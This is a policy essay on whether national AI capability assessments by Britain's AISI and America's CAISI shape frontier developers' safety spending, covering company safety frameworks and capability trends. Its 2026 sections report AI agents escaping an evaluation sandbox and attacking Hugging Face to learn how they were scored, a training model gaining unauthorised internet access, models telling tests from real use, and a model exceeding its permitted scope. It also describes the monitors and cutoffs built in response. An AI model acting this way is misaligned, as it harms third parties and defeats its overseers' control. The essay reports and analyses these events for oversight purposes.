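# Whether national capability assessments can steer AI developers' safety investment

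## What national assessments measure and what they would have to change

A national capability assessment is a government-led evaluation of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and what risks follow. Officials may examine one model or the whole field, once or at intervals. The practice dates from late 2023, when the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and set up a body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), to test advanced models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department.

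The models come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies also decide how much money and effort to put into safety. A government may assess AI for several reasons, such as protecting its own networks or preparing a bill. Whether the assessment also changes what developers spend on safety is a separate question, complicated by competition. A developer that holds back a model for extra safety work may lose customers to rivals that release theirs. A common mandate, which holds all competing developers to the same requirement, would reduce that disadvantage.

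### Model tests, field reports and threat rankings

The narrowest form of assessment is a test of a single model. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. They gave the model tasks in biology, hacking and software development and tried to get past its safeguards. Pre-deployment testing appeals to a government that hopes to influence a company because the findings concern one product, and its developers can still change it.

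AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on evaluations of more than 30 systems to describe how fast AI abilities are growing and in which areas. Periodic reports like this cover the whole field, so a company can accept all the findings and still conclude that its own models need no further safety work.

A national risk assessment starts from threats instead of AI models. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, rates dangers such as pandemics, floods and cyberattacks by likelihood and impact so that ministries can decide which to prepare for first. These ratings may well move public money between departments, but a developer would struggle to work out from them what to do, since a high rating for biological attack does not show which model raises the danger, or by how much.

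Assessments of how well a country governs AI are a different genre, although the titles can sound alike. A recent example is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. The World Internet Conference (2026) describes itself as an international organization, established in July 2022 and headquartered in Beijing. The report comes from a programme of its AI committee, co-led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. No government wrote the report, and it states that it represents no country's position.

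The assessment rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Countries had "relatively stable arrangements" in 51 per cent of cases for institutions and organization, 36 per cent for verification and compliance, 34 per cent for technical safety and evaluation, and 27 per cent for accountability. Only five of the 24 had stable arrangements for risk mitigation and control over deployment. The low scores for evaluation and verification matter for safety investment because a government that lacks skilled evaluators cannot produce a finding worth acting on, and without verification it cannot tell whether a company acted. The assessment warns against reading the figures as a ranking. Its reliance on public information would also tend to make it miss classified testing.

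International syntheses are another related type of report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was published in February with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It summarises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. It is written for policymakers facing what it calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

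Bengio and colleagues also describe two trends that make national testing harder. Models more often distinguish a test from real use, so evaluators can miss a dangerous ability. More of the improvement in models now comes from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so a test result can become outdated even when the underlying model stays the same.

### Safety investment and why outsiders rarely see it

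Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and release time that a developer gives to reducing the risks of its models. Computing power is included because safety experiments run on the same chips that train new models and serve customers. Release time is the delay that a company accepts while it finishes tests or builds safeguards. This delay has no separate line in the accounts, though in a fast-moving market it may cost more than staff salaries.

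Extra safety work has to displace some other use of a laboratory's resources. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that gives 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. In the baseline, the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of its computing power. If the laboratory doubles the safety share to 10 per cent by taking five percentage points from capability research, the pace of that research falls to √(45/50), or about 95 per cent, of its previous level. If it takes the five points from customers instead, capability research keeps its pace and customers lose a ninth of their computing power. The shares are assumptions, so the 5 per cent figure is not evidence of how much computing power any real company allocates to safety research.

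Gan's scenario also has total computing power doubling every six months, so a constant 5 per cent share amounts to twice as much computing power half a year later. A company could truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety computing without having changed its priorities. Public commitments are similarly ambiguous. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems (making them act as people intend). In 2024 a group of researchers around Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI's figure is a share of a fixed stock of chips and the researchers' figure is a share of a budget, so an outsider cannot convert one into the other.

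Part of the measurement problem is that, as Gan points out, safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and legitimate safety research can advance capability. For example, a team that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably has made it both safer and easier to sell. Bookkeeping does not separate the two either. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use.

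Companies have also become less forthcoming. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that the average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in disclosure about computing resources. Evaluators who are given access to a company do only somewhat better. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had high-level access to study how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was studying research speed, but a company has the same reason to hide how it divides its chips.

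One of the few disclosed figures on safety investment comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, through new hires and researchers who moved from other work. The figure does not show how large the effort was to begin with or whether computing power also rose. Release time, another form of safety investment, is hard to measure because outsiders can see when a model comes out but seldom know when the company had meant to release it.

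### From a finding to a budget

A finding could affect safety investment through new information, public reputation, a legal trigger, a condition on release or market access, or direct public funding. One assessment may work through several of these at once.

The simplest way an assessment can affect a developer's safety investment is by giving the developer new information. Government testers may find a weakness that the developer missed, or may know from intelligence work how hostile groups operate. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Because companies run such tests themselves, this is evidence that test results can lead to safeguards, but not that the results have to come from a government. New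 information probably has the most effect when a developer has already committed to a response, for instance in a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

Publishing assessment results lets customers, employees and investors see them, and a company may care more about their opinion than a tester's. The best available example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit outside government, gives AI companies school-style grades. None of the nine sets of grades in the July edition goes above D+ for existential safety. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and the institute found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful.

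Repeated public grading did not prevent that retreat. It may have slowed it, but nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the grades. Changes in rank are also hard to interpret. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, but one of those two places came from xAI's fall from fourth to seventh.

Under a legal trigger, a developer must add safeguards or meet some other duty once its model scores above a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous capability, on an official test. The company no longer decides whether to respond, but how much it must spend depends heavily on how the duty is worded. It can satisfy a duty to "consider" a finding by writing a memorandum, but if it must reach a measurable standard, it has to spend whatever that requires.

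Conditions on release or market access bar a developer from releasing a model, or from selling it to a particular buyer, until the model meets a requirement. Every week of delay costs the developer revenue, which gives it a reason to pay for safety work early. Governments can set such conditions by law or, as large customers, in their purchasing rules. But developers will tend to fund the work that gets a model through the test, which may not be the work that would reduce the risk most.

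A government that finds a gap in safety research can directly fund universities or its own institute to fill it. Total safety work then rises without any company doing more, unless companies cut back because the state has taken over the task.

### Four questions to ask of each case

A rise in safety spending after an assessment is weak evidence that the assessment caused it. Four questions break the claim into steps:

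1. Did the finding reach the developer's plan?
2. Did the plan change because of it?
3. Did resources follow?
4. Did the change last when it became costly?

Documents can often answer the opening question, because a company may cite a government test in its framework or in the material it publishes with a model. It is much harder to establish that the test caused a change in safety work, because developers also test their own models, read the same research as officials and react to accidents. OpenAI reports that growth in its safety work picked up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its own agents broke into a platform that hosts AI models. To credit an official finding with a similar rise, an analyst would look for a change that fits the finding and that the company had not already planned. The evidence would be stronger if rivals that never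 received the finding made no such change.

Resources need a separate check because a developer may revise its plan without assigning any staff or chips to it. Whether a commitment lasts takes longest to judge, because it is easy to keep while the developer is ahead and has computing power to spare. The better test comes when a rival releases first or chips run short. These questions fit public funding poorly, since it can succeed without changing any developer's plan. For public funding, it is more useful to check whether private effort shrank in response.

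### How quickly a finding ages

Even a finding that everyone takes seriously can arrive too late. METR's best-known measure of progress is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's original plot showed that length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. A year holds three such doublings, so a government that publishes annually leaves an eightfold change between editions:

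2^(12/4) = 2³ = 8

If the best model in a field can do two-hour tasks when testing ends, and that length doubles every four months, the best model will manage four-hour tasks after four months, eight-hour tasks after eight months, and sixteen-hour tasks after a year. If drafting and clearance take four months, the finding is already one doubling out of date when it is published, and it is out of date by a factor of sixteen just before the next annual assessment appears. Developers then need more months to hire people or reassign chips.

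The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 on a revised set of tasks, against 109 days on the older set. At those rates, the horizon would grow about seventeenfold and tenfold a year, respectively. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If the doubling time were four months, give or take 10 per cent, the horizon would grow roughly seven- to tenfold a year.

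Estimates for individual models are far less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). This thirteenfold range is wider than the eightfold change that the yearly cycle is said to miss. An assessor could not have said with confidence whether the model had passed a threshold of, say, 20 hours.

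Being able to complete tasks eight times as long does not mean a model is eight times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Researchers also disagree about how far the trend holds outside benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than test tasks. Naam finds that on OpenAI's internal research tasks, the length of task that models completed with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. If growth is slower, an annual report would stay useful for longer. By contrast, METR estimates in a study of Anthropic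 that the company's benchmark scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A doubling time from past years may therefore already be too long.

The choice of tasks accounts for some of this disagreement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November, and Newsroom America reports that the new tasks included far longer and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on some measures but lagged on work that needs judgement. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Dangerous abilities in biology may follow a different curve, so officials cannot assume that a doubling time for software applies to them.

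If the doubling time is four months, an assessor would have to publish more than three times a year to keep the change between editions below a doubling. Testing each model before its release avoids dependence on a publication schedule, provided that developers hand over their models in time and testers retest older models when new techniques make them stronger.

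## Company safety frameworks and what has moved safety spending

A government finding can change a developer's plan only if the developer has some procedure for dealing with it. At most frontier developers, the closest thing to such a procedure is the safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

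Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025 and was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The three companies follow much the same sequence of steps but use different terms for them.

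### From a test result to a safeguard

A framework starts from threat models, which describe who or what might cause harm with an AI system, and how. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for four: people with basic technical training who make known chemical or biological weapons, well-funded teams that develop new ones, AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates research fast enough to upset international security. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

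The effect of an official finding depends partly on which threats a company's framework covers. If a government found that a model could break into well-defended networks, that would match a category in OpenAI's framework, but Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. Anthropic could add the threat to its analysis, since it treats the four threats it lists as a minimum, but its policy doesn't require it to ask a government which threats to include.

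Each threat then needs a capability threshold. Most of Anthropic's are verbal: a model crosses the one for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The threshold for automated research is more exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which gives a ninefold gain:

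- normal pace: 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year
- double the pace: 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year

An outside measurement can come close to this threshold without settling whether it has been crossed. METR, for example, estimated the speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores at just under two, with an interval that includes two. Anthropic would still have to judge whether benchmark scores represent overall capability and whether automation caused the speed-up. A government could give the company the same estimate to consider, but it could not declare the threshold crossed.

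Evaluation is the most obvious way for AISI or CAISI to play a part in company safety frameworks. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which has to describe the evaluations of each covered model, including those by external parties "as appropriate". Anthropic therefore chooses whether to invite a government test, but has to document the result if it uses it as evidence. OpenAI also decides for itself, working with outside evaluators when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and when such testing is feasible.

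Anthropic has found frequent testing hard to sustain. Its early policy called for a full assessment every three months. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges on its policy page that one round finished three days late. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six months. The current policy partly accounts for such growth between assessments by requiring a separate analysis whenever Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

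Once a model crosses a threshold, the framework prescribes safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping at least its "ASL-3" protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous exchanges), access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and tighter security. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical. At both companies, the duty to add safeguards depends on the company's own conclusion that a model has crossed a threshold. Official findings can inform that conclusion, but neither framework lets them replace it.

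A few people decide whether to proceed. At Anthropic, experts draft the Risk Report and usually ask trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. A government could send comments to these two officials at this stage, but they could overrule those comments.

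Anthropic must commission an external review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information an outsider would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within Anthropic's governance, can request a review in other cases. Reviewers recommend ways to reduce risk further, but Anthropic does not commit to adopting them. A government institute might qualify as a reviewer because it has no financial stake in the company, but secrecy rules could stop it from publishing the written findings Anthropic asks for.

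Finally, the company can revise the framework itself. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The May version changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and the July version changed the threshold for automated research. A government test designed around the February wording of either threshold would have used an outdated definition by the summer. A government's finding could also prompt a revision, but Anthropic has no duty to make one.

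Google DeepMind follows a similar order in its 2025 framework. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, the company prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the framework's main provision on governments, information goes from the company to the authorities, which the company aims to alert if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

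### What Anthropic's rewrite changed about pausing

Anthropic's original policy attached stricter consequences to its thresholds than the current one does. As GovAI describes it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. If a government had persuaded Anthropic that a required safeguard was inadequate, the company would have had to fix the safeguard, pause, or change the policy.

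Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include the ASL-3 protections, regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of safety goals on which it grades itself. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments", but they can direct resources. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security.

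The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding. For models that could help develop new biological weapons, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal the model or get past its safeguards. Anthropic expects this to require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. It calls the recommendations its "north star" but will not commit to following them unilaterally. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. That arrangement would be close to a common mandate, and the difference between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations gives a rough idea of the safety work such a mandate might add.

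Anthropic attributes the change to competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

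Commentators disagree about how large a retreat this was. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to release, though he prefers that it change the policy openly rather than break it silently. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary whose author writes in a personal capacity, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A critic discussing that commentary objects that Anthropic could have made the policy conditional on rivals from the start, and that readers reasonably took the old one as unconditional.

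Both sides have a point, since a company can make a firm promise and also reserve the right to withdraw it. The change matters to a government tester because Anthropic previously had to rewrite its policy in public to avoid a pause, and now has to do so in fewer cases. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

### How the competitor clauses differ

All three companies make some of their conduct depend on rivals. OpenAI's clause permits weaker safeguards, while Anthropic's commitments require more caution in certain situations.

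| Framework | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, if it confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment, judges that it does not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | Must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
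| Anthropic | There is strong evidence that all rivals with highly capable models can make such an argument | Must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic | There is strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, available at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | May decline to adopt some of its own |

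*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the key words of OpenAI's clause, "we may adjust our requirements". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company might release even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released one. The clause's conditions make such a release harder, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

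A company rarely knows how capable its rivals' unreleased models are, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. A government whose national assessments cover several developers' models is better placed to know. If it told Anthropic that no rival was close to a highly capable model, that could trigger a commitment to delay. But OpenAI could use a government finding that a rival had released a dangerous model with weak safeguards to help justify relaxing its own.

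Anthropic's delay commitments use "highly capable" only for models past the automated-research threshold, so a finding about biological weapons would not trigger them. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence about its rivals is clear or strong enough.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, measured how far such documents bind the companies that write them. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. Each company received a percentage on each criterion, and all 780 scores come with quotations and reasons that others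 can check.

The method relies largely on an if-then rule. A framework should name a measurable sign of danger and the measurable standard that safeguards must meet if the danger reaches a set level. The developer should commit to pausing if it cannot meet that standard. An outsider could then work out in advance what a given test result obliges the company to do.

The 12 documents fell far short of this. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall with known methods. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20 per cent against 75 per cent.

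The scores on tolerable risk matter most for national assessments. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. If a government estimates the chance that a model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack, but the company has never stated what chance it would tolerate, officials cannot use the company's own standard to show that it must act. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies kept discretion over major steps such as pausing, using phrases like "may consider". Several measured risks relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

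These scores rate documents, and a company's safety work may be better or worse than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and that low scores may be natural in a young field. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent also predates the 2026 rewrite of its framework. Because the frameworks are vague, it is especially useful to look at what companies have done when safety became expensive.

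### What moved resources in 2026

The largest documented shifts at OpenAI followed an accident. In July 2026 the company was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents (models that act through software tools) in an environment it believed was isolated. Between 11 and 13 July the agents got out and broke into the systems of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

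OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company intended to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

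OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and its own preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September it announced that further evaluations had confirmed this. The framework worked roughly as designed here, because the company's tests put a model above a threshold and stronger safeguards followed, including controls on the model's use. OpenAI still released Astra. It later gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and offered it only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

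The pauses were short, but some of the costs continue. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models during training and evaluation for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. This is among the few published figures that tie a safeguard to an amount of computing power, but it does not give a safety budget without the total amount monitored.

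Another stop followed an incident on September 20, when a model in training used a flaw in the network configuration to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on an account the company published in November. OpenAI has since built a control system that can cut off research models' output within 35 seconds of an order.

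The company also dropped its plan to release a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company held the model back to meet its safety standards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The stated cause was therefore the company's own testing, although two security incidents in three months had probably made its managers less willing to release the model despite the test results.

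Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for its main delay, which postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to alignment and related projects. Moving staff who build more capable models is a fairly convincing sign of changed priorities, because it immediately sets back capability research.

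Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins. It also points out that the company kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its public share sale. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the schedule probably did change. The delay mainly affects future models, and its full cost will depend on what rivals release in the meantime.

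Anthropic has also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Compliance would be hard to verify. Safety and security work is exempt, so the rule's value depends on how the company classifies its projects.

Recruitment may also push companies towards safety work. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei describing asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei claims that after a few such messages the other companies become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible where skilled researchers are scarce, but Amodei has an interest in people believing it, and Mowshowitz adds that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

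The companies attribute these changes to incidents, their own tests or their own standards, not to any government finding. AISI or CAISI may have contributed in private, since both test models before release and some of their results are confidential. But the timing favours the companies' explanation, at least at OpenAI, where the first restrictions came immediately after the Hugging Face break-in and addressed the weakness it had exposed. An accident can also put more pressure on a company than an official report, because it has a victim, it attracts press coverage, and the company can hardly dispute that its model is capable of what it has just done.

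### What is known of safety budgets

None of these changes shows what share of a company's resources goes to safety. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to its prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). For scale, one per cent of the 2026 figure would be about $90 million. The total does not show how much went to safety research, because Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool.

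The prospectus also shows how a company describes safety costs to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. On his reading, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators even if its competitors did not, but wanted other steps to slow the frontier to apply across the industry. The pretraining delay suggests the company will bear some costs alone for a limited time.

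OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured is the best-known attempt to set a safety budget in advance. The pledge was meant to support a planned four-year effort by a new Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share.

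## The UK AI Security Institute: regular testing without power to compel

AISI tests models from companies that set their own safety budgets, and it has no legal power to make them spend more. It can tell a developer what is wrong with a model, publish its findings or brief ministers. Any effect it has on safety investment must come through one of those routes or through research the government funds.

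### Remit, money and access

AISI's job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It took its present name in February 2025, when it was run by the science and technology department, DSIT. DSIT's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, made the focus on security explicit. It lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud among the institute's concerns, and rules out work on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2026 the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT and moved AISI into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

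The institute's roughly 100 employees come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which reprints a New York Times report, puts the institute's government backing at £360 million (about $480 million), compared with about $10 million in 2026 for CAISI, its American counterpart. Mint's *AI oversight* gives £240 million in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The two British totals may cover different periods, but by either figure AISI has far more money than CAISI. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reports that the £120 million added in the October 2026 budget is for developing standards against the technology's risks.

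No British law obliges a developer to let AISI test its models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, and AISI announced closer partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. These agreements have given AISI access that most governments lack. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

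### From access to a fix

A pre-deployment test starts when a developer gives AISI access to an unreleased version of a model. This version sometimes has different safeguards from the public one, which helps testers see what the model can do when nothing blocks it. Testers often cannot train the model further for a particular task, so they may underestimate what a determined user could get it to do.

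AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, sets out three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they find something worrying, testers spend another one to two weeks probing by hand and developing new attacks. The most serious cases get several weeks of work by specialists, which can include trials of how much the model helps people with a task. AISI described this scheme as a goal it was still working towards. On these timescales, if a developer hands over its model two weeks before launch, AISI may have time for little more than the automated tests.

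AISI then gives the company its findings in private. Xander Davies, who leads one of its red teams (groups that simulate attacks), told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. AISI can attack the repaired system again if the company lets it. Some findings eventually appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests had found the model exceeding its permitted scope.

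Outsiders seldom see the steps in between. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that, until December 2025, the institute had shared its results mainly with companies and within government. That makes it hard to tell whether a weak safeguard improved because of AISI or because the company had already noticed the problem.

In chemistry and biology, AISI also assesses models against the companies' own risk thresholds, so a company can use the results directly in its safety framework. But AISI considers the science too immature to certify models as safe, so a developer that ignores a finding has not failed any official test.

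### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the closest Britain has come to a periodic national assessment of the whole field. It combines results from two years of testing and focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025.

| Area | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
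| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the expert score, 2022 | Up to 60% above it, 2025 |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat biological safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

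Some of these figures sound more dramatic than they are. Biologists with doctorates or similar experience scored only 38 per cent on AISI's biology questions, so a model that scored 60 per cent higher answered about 61 per cent correctly (38 × 1.6). The self-replication figure covers 11 of the 20 tasks in AISI's benchmark, and the tasks are simplified versions of what a model would need to do to copy itself across the internet. Models did best at early steps such as obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

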